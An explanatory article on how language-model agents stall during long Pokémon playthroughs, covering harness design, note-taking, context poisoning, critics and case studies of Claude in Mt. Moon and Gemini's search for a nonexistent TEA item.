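# Stall patterns of language models in long game playthroughs and their real-world analogues

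## How a long run works and what counts as a stall

Since early 2025, developers have let large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, play Pokémon games for days or weeks with little human help. Many of these runs stall, meaning the model keeps pressing buttons but gets no further in the game. Qingze Hu (2026) describes a simple case in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. A small model on a local computer wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, and for more than 1,800 turns it acted on that line instead of the live picture of the game. Hu abandoned the run. By comparison, Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 later needed 1,785 turns in Hu's software to win the first of the game's eight badges.

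The best-known series of runs is Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream by David Hershey of Anthropic. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey says he wanted to see how Claude copes with very long tasks. The stream shows the model's written reasoning beside the game, so viewers can see how a mistake forms and how long it lasts. Claude took more than a year to finish Pokémon Red. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) dates the win to May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 finished a remake, FireRed, from screenshots alone, a claim Hu set out to check.

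### Steps, summaries and the context window

A language model takes in text and images and outputs only text, so it relies on surrounding software to press buttons. Developers call this software a harness or scaffold. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent. Each pass through the loop is called a step.

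Hu's harness is simple, at about 800 lines of code. At each step, it sends the model a screenshot and the model's own notes. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and calls one of two tools. One presses Game Boy buttons and the other overwrites the notes. The harness passes the button presses to an emulator (a program that imitates the console), waits until the picture stops changing and takes the next screenshot.

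The number of button presses in a step varies by model. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 button presses per call in this harness, while a Qwen model from Alibaba pressed a single button 60% of the time. A thousand steps by one model can therefore cover far more of the game than a thousand by another. Other harnesses also count steps differently.

The model retains nothing between steps. As Anthropic explains, the harness has to resend the earlier conversation each time, and it can send only what fits in the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. A full playthrough doesn't fit in any existing window. Anthropic has also found that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills.

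So harnesses shorten the history, a technique Anthropic calls compaction. Every 20 steps, Hu's harness prompts the model to write down where it is, what has worked and what it will do next. It then replaces the whole history, including pictures, with that summary. Joel Zhang's harness for Gemini does the same every 100 turns, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Both Zhang's harness and the one on the Claude stream give the model more help than Hu's. According to Justis Mills's *The Blackout Strategy* (2025), Claude on the early stream had screenshots with walkable squares marked, values read directly from the game's memory, a tool for walking to a chosen spot, and as many note files as it wanted. Zhang's harness fills in a map as Gemini explores. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini acts as a critic, reading the same context as the player and trying to point out the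 player's errors.

### Why so much depends on the notes

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and playing a game does not change them. The model therefore keeps its general knowledge throughout a run, including a lot about Pokémon. Fable 5, for example, wrote the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, into its notes 141 turns before it received the item. But the model has no record of its own run beyond the context window, except in text it wrote itself or in something the harness keeps for it, like Gemini's map. Each new summary replaces the last, so a detail stays in the summary only if the model copies it each time. The notes stay until the model edits them.

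In *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Julian Bradshaw (2025) compares Claude's situation to that of a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and has to keep track of life on paper. One wrong assumption in a note could wreck Claude's progress for days, but with a good note it could play about as well as a person.

Models differ widely in the notes they keep. Anthropic reports that after 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 at the same point had 10 files, three badges and a list of lessons from its own failures. One of those lessons records a long stretch of wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID". This note saves many steps if it is correct, but steers the model away from the exit if the exit is in that wall. A model that reads the note a week later has no memory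 of the test and cannot tell from the wording whether the note is correct.

### What the game demands

Pokémon Red and Blue are two nearly identical role-playing games from 1996. The player walks a character through towns, countryside and caves and trains a team of creatures to fight. Defeating each of the eight gym leaders earns a badge, and the player needs all eight to reach the final battles. If the whole team faints, the character returns to the last healing centre and has to walk back.

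Models have more trouble navigating than fighting. Caves are mazes on several floors, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours of a single run in an early one, Mt. Moon. Some required items lie in out-of-the-way rooms. Certain moves open paths: CUT removes small trees, SURF crosses water and STRENGTH pushes boulders. The boulder puzzles in the last cave require STRENGTH, which the player gets by finding a set of gold teeth in a nature reserve and trading them to its warden. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the teeth on its first visit and had to come back for them much later.

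Game Rant, citing the website HowLongToBeat, says a person needs 26 hours to finish the main story. Bradshaw, who used this figure in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), concedes that it is skewed towards habitual gamers, so it is only a rough benchmark. One reader recalled being unable as a child to work out how to leave the first room, because the exit is a carpet on which the player has to stand and press down. Bradshaw answered that people also get stuck but are much better at getting unstuck, since they try new things and learn from their mistakes.

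### Five patterns behind a stall

A stall is a stretch of a run, long relative to the rest of it, in which the agent keeps acting but reaches no new milestone. A milestone is a point of progress that anyone can check, such as a badge won or a cave crossed, or in other kinds of work a sale or a passed test. The length of the gaps depends on how closely the milestones are spaced. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) sets 15 milestones on the way to the first badge of a later game, Pokémon Emerald. Hu logged eight on Fable 5's way to its first badge, and the longest gap was 478 turns. If only badges counted, all 1,785 turns would be a single gap.

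Milestones show that a run has stopped but not why. Identifying the cause requires reading the log, and five patterns account for much of what readers find there.

In a loop, the model keeps returning to the same places and repeating the same actions without using any new information. An observer can identify a loop from positions and button presses alone. The term refers only to the behaviour, whatever its cause, so a loop often occurs alongside one of the other patterns. Researchers have tested several possible causes in controlled experiments.

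A persistent false belief is visible in the reasoning when the model repeats a wrong claim after the next screen contradicts it. The belief can persist without being saved in the model's notes. The model may repeatedly misread the same object, or the error may come from training. For example, when Hu ran a Qwen model on Pokémon Crystal, the model placed itself in Professor Oak's laboratory, a location from Red and Blue.

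A wrong entry in a model's notes can keep an error going after the original mistake has left the context window. If a wrong claim comes back right after a summary has wiped the history, before the model could have misread the screen again, the notes are probably the source. The best check is to correct the file and see whether the behaviour stops. *Research Notes*, an account of three models playing Pokémon Red, mentions wrong map labels that could distract a model for up to hundreds of actions, such as one that marked a random piece of ground as an entrance. Google DeepMind uses the term context poisoning for misinformation that has spread through an agent's goals and summaries, where it is hard to remove. Losing correct notes also causes problems. A viewer commenting on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* recalls that Opus 4.6 recorded what a puzzle switch looks like, then deleted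 the line while tidying its files.

Goal fixation is a problem with the model's goal, and its beliefs may all be true. For example, a boulder may really be in the way, but the model keeps trying to get past it before it has STRENGTH, even though other goals are open. In the log, the stated goal stays the same for hundreds of steps while the model repeatedly passes up other opportunities.

Failure to change strategy looks similar, except that the goal is sound and within reach but the method fails. A search for repeated actions can miss this stall, because a model that checks a wall for hidden exits one square at a time does something slightly different at each step. The sign is that the model's first method has failed many times and it still hasn't tried others, such as taking another ladder or talking to a bystander. Karten and colleagues report that GPT models stuck with poor plans for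 hours or days. Gemini models instead switched back and forth between contradictory goals, which amounts to a loop through goals rather than places.

### How one misreading becomes a loop

One of these patterns can lead to another. In the invented log below, the player is in a cave whose only exit is a ladder to the east, and a dark rock in the north wall looks a little like a ladder. The harness clears the history every 20 steps.

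| Step | On the screen | What the model writes | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,101 | Dark rock to the north, ladder far to the east | Reasoning: "That looks like a ladder to the north." | up, up, up |
| 2,102 | Player against the rock | Reasoning: "Blocked. I may be one square off." | left, up |
| 2,104 | The same rock | Note: "Exit ladder in north wall. Way in not found yet." | none |
| 2,110 | History cleared | Summary: "Found the exit ladder. Next: reach it." | none |
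| 2,111 | Rock, ladder to the east | Goal: "Reach north ladder before anything else." | up, up |
| 2,117 | The same rock | Reasoning: "My notes place the ladder here." | right, up |
| 2,123 | East ladder three squares away | Reasoning: "That one is not the exit. Back north." | left, left, up |
| 2,130 | History cleared | Summary: "North ladder confirmed. Nine approaches failed." | none |
| 2,131 | The same rock | Reasoning: "Try from the left." | left, up |
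| 2,149 | The same rock | Reasoning: "Try from the left." | left, up |

The misreading at step 2,101 does almost no harm, and the next screen is evidence against it. The harm starts at step 2,104, when the model drops "looks like" and records its guess in the notes as a fact. Six steps later, the summary leaves out the bump against the rock, the one observation that could have corrected the note. By step 2,123 the model has a real ladder in front of it and turns away, which is goal fixation. After nine failures, it has concluded only that it came from the wrong side, and from step 2,131 it repeats itself.

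After the 1,800-turn accident, Hu added a prompt rule telling the model to treat its notes as past guesses and to retest any note that it is stuck. Fable 5 then avoided that trap, but it is also a far better model, so we can't tell from its run how much the rule helped. A critic doesn't always catch errors. Mills writes that the critic on the Claude stream read the false claim that Claude had already crossed Mt. Moon and strongly agreed with it.

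### Lookalikes

Some runs are slow but not stalled. Fable 5 tested walls it should have remembered and took needless detours on its way to the first badge, but it kept reaching milestones. In others, no series of available actions leads to the next milestone, so the task is impossible and a change of belief or method would not help.

A fault in the harness can look just like a stall from outside. In the log, the model picks a sensible action and the software fails to carry it out or show the result. An early version of Hu's harness cut off the model's replies at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). The model hit that limit mid-reasoning 32 times and took no action on those steps.

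Justified persistence is the hardest case to classify. Hu also ran Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, where it spent 763 turns, with several restarts, without getting across one early stretch of road. It had correctly worked out that a player can jump down a ledge but not climb back up. It tried the gaps along the ledge in order, wrote down each failure and revised its plan. The run counts as a stall because the model reached no milestone, but it fits none of the five patterns well because the model kept using what it learned.

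Eventual success doesn't show that the weeks before it were well spent, because an agent with unlimited time can stumble on many answers. The *Opus 4.5 Follow-up* nonetheless concludes that "persistence does wonders", since viewers kept declaring the run doomed and Claude kept stumbling on the answer eventually. Giving up can also be a mistake. Opus 4.7 left a dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights it up, although its harness already marked the squares it could walk on, and one viewer judged that it would have done better to stay. Persistence is reasonable when each attempt rules something out and no better option is apparent at the time.

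### What would count as the same failure elsewhere

Agents also stall when they run shops, write software or use a computer with an open-ended goal. To show that one of the Pokémon patterns has recurred there, we need to see the same sequence in the log, not just a low score. The agent has to form a belief, record it in a note, and keep acting on the note despite evidence against it.

Karten and colleagues describe a Qwen model that used up its time in Pokémon battles calculating damage, even working out whether water beats fire, while the battle moved on. The win–loss record would have shown only that it was a weak player. They also note that the early public runs mixed up the model and the harness, so nobody could tell which one deserved the credit. Blame is just as hard to assign. A simulated shop may go broke because the agent set bad prices, because the ordering tool failed or because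 too few customers came. If its log contains a note about a delivery that never arrived, followed by days of attempts to sell the missing stock, the shop run shows the same sequence as the cave example.

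## Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost in Mt. Moon and Cerulean City

David Hershey's stream opened to the public in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), includes a chart showing it winning three badges, while Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. The announcement also praises the model for "questioning previous assumptions". On the stream, the model then spent more than three days in Mt. Moon, an early cave, and almost three days there on its next attempt. Later Claude models cross Mt. Moon quickly and stall later in the game, so these results describe only one model in the spring of 2025.

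The praise and the stalls can be reconciled. Anthropic's chart covers 35,000 actions, which *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* puts at about 140 hours of play. Hershey was also comparing Claude 3.7 with older models. He told Engadget that it would still act on a guess for hours, but that its predecessors would have done so forever.

### The harness on the stream

In an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), Hershey explains that he gave Claude the tool for walking to a chosen spot because Claude was bad at working out its position relative to its destination. Another tool let Claude edit the knowledge base, a set of notes that the harness placed in every prompt.

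After every 30 actions, Claude summarised what it had done and the harness cleared the rest. The critic then pointed out errors and gaps in the knowledge base. Claude took 16,884 actions in the first three days of the stream, or roughly 235 an hour, so it wrote a summary about every eight minutes. The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter whose author watched the stream, gives a similar interval of ten minutes. At this pace, Claude would take about 18,000 actions over 78 hours in a cave and write about 600 summaries, any of which could leave out a detail permanently.

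Hershey deliberately limited the help he gave Claude. He told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that would only have tested whether Claude can follow instructions. One line of his prompt may have mattered a good deal, though. According to a commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, it told Claude to trust its recorded memories over its instincts, because its knowledge of the game often did more harm than good. This is sensible advice for a model that only partly remembers a walkthrough, but it also gives the model less reason to doubt a note that is wrong.

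### Three days in a cave

Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* counts a test as run 1, so the two long stalls in Mt. Moon were in runs 2 and 3, with the 78-hour stall in run 2. Some viewers call these runs the first and second.

Claude walked in circles. It went back to trainers (computer-controlled opponents) it had already beaten and tried to talk to them. It often failed because it didn't understand why its button presses had no effect. It inched along solid walls looking for exits. It chose a route that looked shorter but was a trap over the longer one that led out.

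A viewer who posts as MrCheeze noticed that Claude's notes contributed to its circling. Claude had written that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through the eastern barrier, but it tested the eastern wall again every time the wall came into view. Once, it reached a ladder it had rarely got to, then immediately ran back to check whether another ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, led anywhere. MrCheeze concluded that frequent mentions of a place in its notes made Claude more likely to return there. This hinders exploration, since a place with many entries has usually been searched already.

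All of this is a loop, and the wall-testing is also a failure to change strategy. The entry about the eastern wall was apparently right but Claude did not act on it, so this is not a case of a wrong entry in the notes. Perhaps mentioning a wall in the notes draws the model's attention to it more than it deters the model from testing it.

### Losing on purpose

Before run 3, Hershey gave Claude a new memory system, with short-term and long-term text files that it could edit, store and archive. Bradshaw quotes a friend who thought it improved Claude's navigation. About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, all of Claude's Pokémon fainted in a battle, and the game returned the player to the healing centre outside the cave's entrance. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side, so it recorded Mt. Moon as cleared and deleted its notes on the route through.

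The mistake had some logic to it. Claude was right that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, which lies beyond the mountain. But the road on both sides of the mountain is called Route 4, and only the cave connects the two stretches, so Claude could not detect its mistake from the name alone. It searched the near stretch for a path to the city and found none. Whenever it wandered back into the cave, it assumed it had gone backwards and needed to get out.

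The fastest way out was to let the whole team faint on purpose. Claude called this the blackout strategy, wrote a file on it, and used it at least eight times in a row. MrCheeze saw it give up this way when it was well on its way to the real exit. Gemini 2.5 Pro later began losing on purpose too, in Pokémon Blue.

Each defeat looked like a success to Claude because it woke up outside the cave, as it had predicted, at a place it had recorded as lying beyond the mountain. The plan failed only later, on the road, where Claude could attribute the missing path to not having looked hard enough. Even Engadget presented the deliberate fainting as one of the model's "more novel solutions", in a passage about its improved planning.

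A persistent false belief entered Claude's notes and the correct notes disappeared, which resulted in context poisoning. The false belief led to goal fixation on a road that doesn't exist, and Claude repeated the sequence of cave, defeat and search in a loop. Claude did invent a new strategy, but it served a mistaken goal.

The critic first made matters worse by agreeing with Claude that it had crossed the mountain. MrCheeze put the chances of Claude questioning this belief at "basically zero". But at around hour 68, Claude left the cave on the right side. According to a commenter on Bradshaw's post, just before this the critic had correctly identified that Claude was in a loop, and Claude had decided to go through Mt. Moon after all.

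The critic misjudged which side of the mountain the healing centre was on because it worked from Claude's own records and had no separate way of checking. It could still spot the loop, since repetition is visible in the records even if every claim in them is false. The commenter also guessed that Hershey had prompted the critic to look for loops. The report of the rescue comes from a single viewer, and Claude might have got out anyway, since MrCheeze had allowed that it could get lost in the cave and stumble on the exit. Still, the rescue fits a guess by Bradshaw's friend that a person giving Claude some guidance once an hour would have got it ten times further.

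Run 3 took 69 hours to reach Cerulean City, nine fewer than run 2. About 44 of those hours came after the lost battle. The difference between the runs is weak evidence about whether the new files helped, because each memory system had only one run and a freak misunderstanding occurred in the middle of the second.

### Cerulean City

Run 2 had already ended in Cerulean City. The player has to visit Bill, a Pokémon researcher who lives north of the city, before the way south opens, and Claude never worked this out. According to Bradshaw, it walked in circles, kept entering the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. MrCheeze recalls that by then the knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about Claude's progress and how to continue, and that Claude was obsessed with the city's southern wall.

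The two accounts fit together. South is where the story leads, but only after Bill, so Claude was fixed on a premature goal, and its notes kept it there. The person running the stream remarked that "some runs just are cursed" and put a reset to a vote. The run ended at 35,000 actions, of which Mt. Moon had taken roughly half. (Bradshaw also writes that run 2 reached Vermilion City, the next town to the south. That is hard to square with a run that ended because Claude hadn't talked to Bill.)

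After visiting Bill, the player leaves Cerulean City by entering a burgled house through the front and going out the back. *Research Notes* reports that Claude marked this "Trashed House" as explored without having seen its back half, then failed to find the exit for days. This is the clearest case of a wrong note on the stream. Claude had been in the house, and nothing on the screen contradicted the note. If Claude had marked only the front half as explored, the note would have left open whether there was an exit at the back.

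Issy van der Velde's *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red is going as well* describes how Claude got through the house and escaped the city after dozens of hours, then saw a character standing outside the gym and jumped down a one-way ledge to talk to them. The jump put it back in the city. Claude had almost certainly spoken to this character before, so the jump is part of a loop, but none of the five patterns quite covers the decision to jump. That decision is nearly the reverse of goal fixation, since Claude dropped a good goal for something trivial.

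Even journalists disagreed about where the exit was. Frank Landymore, in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, writes that Claude was looking for a "gatehouse" to Route 5, the road south, and thinks it needed to cut down some trees. On a first visit, the exit must be through the house, because the player only receives the move CUT in Vermilion City, from the captain of the S.S. Anne.

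*Research Notes* lists further failures from Cerulean City and from that ship:

| What Claude did | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Took another character for Misty, the gym leader, and decided that it had missed some step on the way to the badge | Persistent false belief |
| Declared that the gym was the Trashed House and that the game's memory must be mistaken | Persistent false belief |
| Noted that it should try pressing up near the ship, after an instruction to walk "up the gangplank", although the way in is down | Wrong entry in the notes |
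| Took several passengers for the captain and talked to them for hours in the hope of getting CUT | Persistent false belief, failure to change strategy |
| Kept leaving the ship because it thought that the passengers' remarks were critical to progress | Goal fixation |

By April 2025, Claude was back in Mt. Moon. More than 100 times, it had tried to cross, gotten stuck, used the move DIG to return to the entrance, and started again. Like the blackouts, DIG was a quick way out of trouble that also erased Claude's progress.

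The letter in which Claude formally requested a reset, which retellings of its troubles often include, predates the public stream and Claude's time in Cerulean City. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* dates it to June 2024, when Claude had got stuck in a corner and kept trying to run from battles that can't be escaped. Hershey told MLOps Community that he was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month, so that model must have written the letter. It was a case of giving up, which Claude 3.7 hardly ever did. A machine-generated summary on Summify of one of Hershey's talks also describes older models as asking for resets and newer ones as more tenacious.

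### Eyes, memory, patience or judgement

Viewers of the stream blamed Claude's poor vision, short memory, lack of boredom or weak executive function, meaning the ability to set goals, rank them and keep track of them. The anonymous *Research Notes* partly tests these ideas by running Claude 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same harness. The harness was Hershey's basic version with additions, including a critic and labels the model could attach to map squares.

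The evidence comes only from the opening hours of the game, because the author estimated that sending the models through Mt. Moon would cost about $1,500 and never did it. The notes contain impressions and striking cases but no success rates, and the author kept adjusting the prompts and tools.

Hershey complained mainly about the models' poor vision, and the notes support this. In the first room of the game, all three models usually headed for the bed or a potted plant, stated confidently that the stairs were there, and needed 50 to 70 actions or more to find the real ones. The models tried to walk through impassable squares even when the harness covered them in red. Some stalls were purely visual. In the run being streamed at the time, Claude had to cut down a particular tree to progress but couldn't tell it from the trees around it.

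The models also held on to mistakes after they had better information, which poor vision can't explain. The harness gave the location as text read from the game's memory, but the models kept claiming the text was wrong until the author sternly forbade it. In one run, o3 saw the stairs and walked directly to them, which no other model did. In the same run, it misplaced the three balls holding the starter Pokémon by two squares and spent hundreds of actions on the wrong spot.

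The case of o3 is also evidence against short memory as the main cause. It was the best of the three at keeping track of a long context, and the author thought this hurt its play because it remembered its own mistakes so well. It once spent 800 actions, costing about $100, because it mistook another place for a Pokémon healing centre. Forgetting did set Claude back on the stream, especially when it deleted its Mt. Moon notes, but it had already formed the false belief by then.

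The models also have no sense of time, so they don't notice when a puzzle has taken them days, and they may not write down the solution. A commenter on *Research Notes* saw that Claude wrote many notes about its wrong ideas while it struggled on the stream, but at most one about the right step, which seemed easy when it finally took it. If Claude also tended to return to places that its notes mentioned often, as MrCheeze believed, then each long failure made another visit to the same spot more likely.

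MrCheeze thought Claude kept going back to dead ends, despite notes about them, because it never got impatient. Van der Velde made a similar point when Claude was stuck in a back garden in Cerulean City, saying that a frustrated human would start walking into walls. That would have worked there, because the way out is through the backs of the houses.

*Research Notes* describes an attempt to supply some of this missing impatience. If a model went too long without marking any progress, the harness coloured every square it had already visited blue, to push it towards new ground. This helped only slightly. It helped more to add a line to the prompt about using the blue squares for a depth-first search, which means following one path to its end before backing up to the last fork. Claude then made a credible attempt at an early forest maze, though it lost confidence just short of the exit. A reminder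 that time is passing seems to do little for a model that has no other method to try. Claude 3.5's letter suggests the same, since that model did reach the point of quitting but could think of nothing to do except start over.

The remaining explanation is Bradshaw's, that Claude lacks executive function. His friend had watched Claude either train its team or move forward, but not both at once, and had seen it declare a goal achieved and delete the files. A commenter objected that Bradshaw was confusing vision, memory and executive function, and that Claude's executive function on its own might be as good as a human's. The objection is fair, because almost any bad decision can be called a failure of executive function.

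*Research Notes* offers a narrower explanation that accounts for more: the models have a poor "grasp on reality", meaning they can't tell what is probably true from what is unlikely or impossible. All three knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass outside town, yet they sometimes mistook his aide in the laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the scene, even after talking to the aide more than once. A claim in their context outweighed what they knew about the game. Much the same seems to have happened in Run 3 in Mt. Moon, where one unsupported line about having cleared the cave outweighed two days of evidence. But Hershey's prompt on the stream had told Claude to prioritize its notes, so the harness may be partly to blame.

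The three models differed in how long they held on to a mistake. Claude was noticeably better than the other two at occasionally stopping to call its own earlier claims nonsense, and the author thought this might be its greatest strength.

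## Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs in Pokémon Blue

On the shared harness in *Research Notes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was slower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to drop its mistakes. Yet Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before any Claude model finished Pokémon Red. It played on a separate stream, Gemini Plays Pokémon, where it had more help than Claude had. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, ran the stream and built its harness. *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's technical report on the model, describes the playthroughs and several false beliefs that delayed Gemini for hours.

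Zhang streamed two complete runs. He developed the harness during the first, changing it whenever Gemini had trouble, and left it unchanged during the second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Time to finish the game | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, March | Preview, May |
| Harness | Changed during play | Fixed |
| Prompt about prior knowledge | No instruction to ignore it | "Play as a newcomer" |
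| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Seafoam Islands, a hard optional cave | Bypassed | Crossed |

Run 2 took half as long, but too many things changed at once to credit any one of them. Luck also plays a part. Each visit to the Safari Zone, the nature reserve with the gold teeth, costs money and ends after 500 steps. One of Gemini's failures in run 1 happened because its bag was full and it couldn't pick up an item it needed. Julian Bradshaw mentions this in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, written in April 2025 during the first run. He thought a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs.

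### What the harness supplied

Each turn, Gemini received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, along with text that the harness read from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of the team. It also received a text map of the squares it had explored. These squares stayed on the map permanently, each labelled with its type (water, ground, a tree that CUT removes), any exit it led to and the number of visits. In Mt. Moon, Claude had to rely on its own notes for much of this information, whereas Gemini did not write its map and so could not introduce errors into it.

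Gemini wrote its own goals and summaries. It kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus lesser ones for exploration, preparation, contingency plans and team composition. It wrote a summary every 100 turns. These accumulated in its context, and every 1,000 turns the harness had Gemini compress them again. The critic, Guidance Gemini, ran every 25 turns. Bradshaw counted about 68,000 actions by 19 April, with the first two days missing, or roughly 140 an hour. At that rate, the critic ran every 11 minutes, and Gemini wrote a summary every 43 minutes and compressed its summaries every seven hours.

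Gemini could call two specialised solvers for hard puzzles. The pathfinder planned routes, and the other solver handled the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave. Zhang added the boulder solver after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles there and slowed down on the rest. Each solver was another instance of Gemini with a narrower prompt, and it worked through the possible moves in its reasoning without running any search code. The pathfinder found routes of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150.

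When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had got further than Claude, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." A commenter on Bradshaw's post pointed to the navigation tools. Claude's could only reach squares on the screen, so Claude had to find its own way around larger obstacles, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map Gemini had already explored. The model also mattered, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple paths when Google DeepMind tried it on the same harness.

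Zhang gave one specific hint, that the player has to talk to a certain villain twice to get a key. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page about the project, explains that this is due to a bug that the developers fixed in a later version of the game. If Gemini had got stuck there, the bug would have been largely responsible.

Gemini needed the text from the game's memory because it read the Game Boy screen poorly, despite high scores on tests with real-world images. Once it had the text, it hardly needed the images. When Zhang removed them during one part of the game, Gemini played roughly as well as before. Misreading the images was therefore probably not the cause of Gemini's stalls on this harness, although Bradshaw, who had watched both streams, suspected that poor vision was the main obstacle for both models. Zhang's test was short, though, and it doesn't show how Gemini would have played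 with images alone.

### An item from another game

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called TEA. Pokémon Blue has no such item, but Gemini 2.5 Pro several times became convinced that it needed the TEA. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

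In this episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixated on an impossible goal, a problem Google DeepMind's report discusses alongside context poisoning. The report doesn't include the episode's log, but the harness's design shows how one mistaken memory could last so long.

Gemini's mistake comes from its training text, which covered both the original games and the remakes. These share a map, most of their characters and nearly all of their plot, and Gemini recalled a fact that is true of the remakes but not of Pokémon Blue. Playing the game can't correct what the model learned in training.

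Gemini then turns the memory into a goal. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a software developer's reading of the report, treats this as the decisive step. A passing thought about tea would disappear by the next summary unless Gemini copied it, but an entry in the goal list comes back every turn until Gemini changes it. Writing the memory as a goal also changes a claim that Gemini could check ("The guard may want tea") into a task ("find the TEA") that only prompts more searching.

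The search then fills the history. Gemini goes from building to building, and its reasoning at each stop mentions the TEA. When it summarises 100 turns of this, the hunt goes into the summary. After 1,000 turns, it compresses the accumulated summaries, which are consistent with one another because they all come from the same mistaken memory, though nothing in their wording shows this.

The game offers little evidence against the belief. The guard really is thirsty, and failing to find tea in one building doesn't rule out its being in another. Claude's search for a road past Mt. Moon had the same weakness.

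Finally, the error is hard to remove because it is stored in several places. If Gemini deletes the TEA from its goals, the summaries still mention it, and Gemini reads those summaries when it next sets its goals. Any belief that lasts more than about seven hours has also been through at least one compression, which may well have removed any doubts recorded in the earlier summaries. Google DeepMind writes that poisoned context "can often take a very long time to undo".

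But weak evidence can't be the whole explanation. In another example from the report, Gemini proposed going into a house and coming out again: "Then, hopefully the guard who is blocking the entrance might move." That idea takes a few seconds to test, and the result is easy to see. Google DeepMind says that when the same misinformation appears in so many parts of its context, the model can ignore common sense and keep repeating the same incorrect statement. Google DeepMind also attributes Gemini's version of the blackout strategy to context poisoning.

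Gemini needed persistent goals to complete long tasks, so holding them more loosely would not have been the right fix. For example, the player needs the move FLASH to light up dark caves. To get it, Gemini had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, go back to find the man who hands out the move, fetch a Pokémon that could learn it and then teach it. That takes far more than 100 turns, so Gemini could finish only because the harness kept the goal after the earlier turns were gone from its history. The harness preserved the goal of finding the TEA in the same way.

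### A critic with the same memory

The critic was there to point out hallucinations, but *Gemini 2.5* names it, along with goal-setting, as a source of delusions. Zhang's page helps explain why. Each critique included a "Walkthrough" that told Gemini what to do next. The critic wrote this from its own training knowledge, and Zhang warns that it could often be wrong or incomplete.

A critic that only reads the player's context can accept a false claim in it, as Claude's did in Mt. Moon. *Research Notes* reports that this happened occasionally on the shared harness. If the critic also gives directions, it can introduce new false claims. Guidance Gemini was the same model as the player, so it was likely to mix up the same games. If the player half-remembered the TEA and the critic then recommended looking for it, the player would seem to have two independent sources when it had only one.

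The critic in *Research Notes* still helped more than it hurt, mainly by getting models out of silly loops. It can do this without information about where the drink is, because it only has to detect that hundreds of turns of searching have found nothing. The walkthrough was the riskier part of the design. Zhang considered using a real one from outside, which would have settled the question of the TEA immediately, but decided against it for fairness.

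### Playing as a newcomer

For run 2, Zhang tried to prevent such hallucinations by telling Gemini to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. The prompt was also meant to give a cleaner test of whether Gemini could reason its way through the game.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that the prompt seems to have worked at least in part, since Gemini avoided several hallucinations from other games. It may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. Gemini needs the prompt because it can't reliably distinguish its knowledge of Blue from its knowledge of FireRed, so it has to set both aside.

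The prompt also left other ways for false beliefs to arise. Zhang's page on the second run still describes a critic that writes walkthroughs from training knowledge, so knowledge the player was supposed to forget could still reach it through the critic. Beliefs that Gemini formed during play, such as the one about the house and the guard, don't depend on knowledge of other games. For those, the prompt carries the same risk as David Hershey's instruction to Claude to trust its notes.

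The model version and the harness also differed between the two runs, so the main evidence that the prompt helped is that particular errors did not come back. This is better evidence than the shorter time, because a mix-up with the remakes is easy to recognise.

### Goals that look close

Gemini also had trouble with places where the goal is in sight but the way there starts by leading away from it. Google DeepMind calls this a "topological trap", after the shape of the reasoning that the puzzle requires, and found it in three parts of the game:

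- In the Rocket Hideout, a villains' base with floor tiles that send the player spinning in a fixed direction, an item and the right staircase both lie to the south on the third basement floor. The player can only reach them the long way round.
- Route 13 is a maze with a single way through, along a narrow passage at the top.
- On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right all the way to a switch in the upper left, and ignore the other boulders, ladders and exits to the south.

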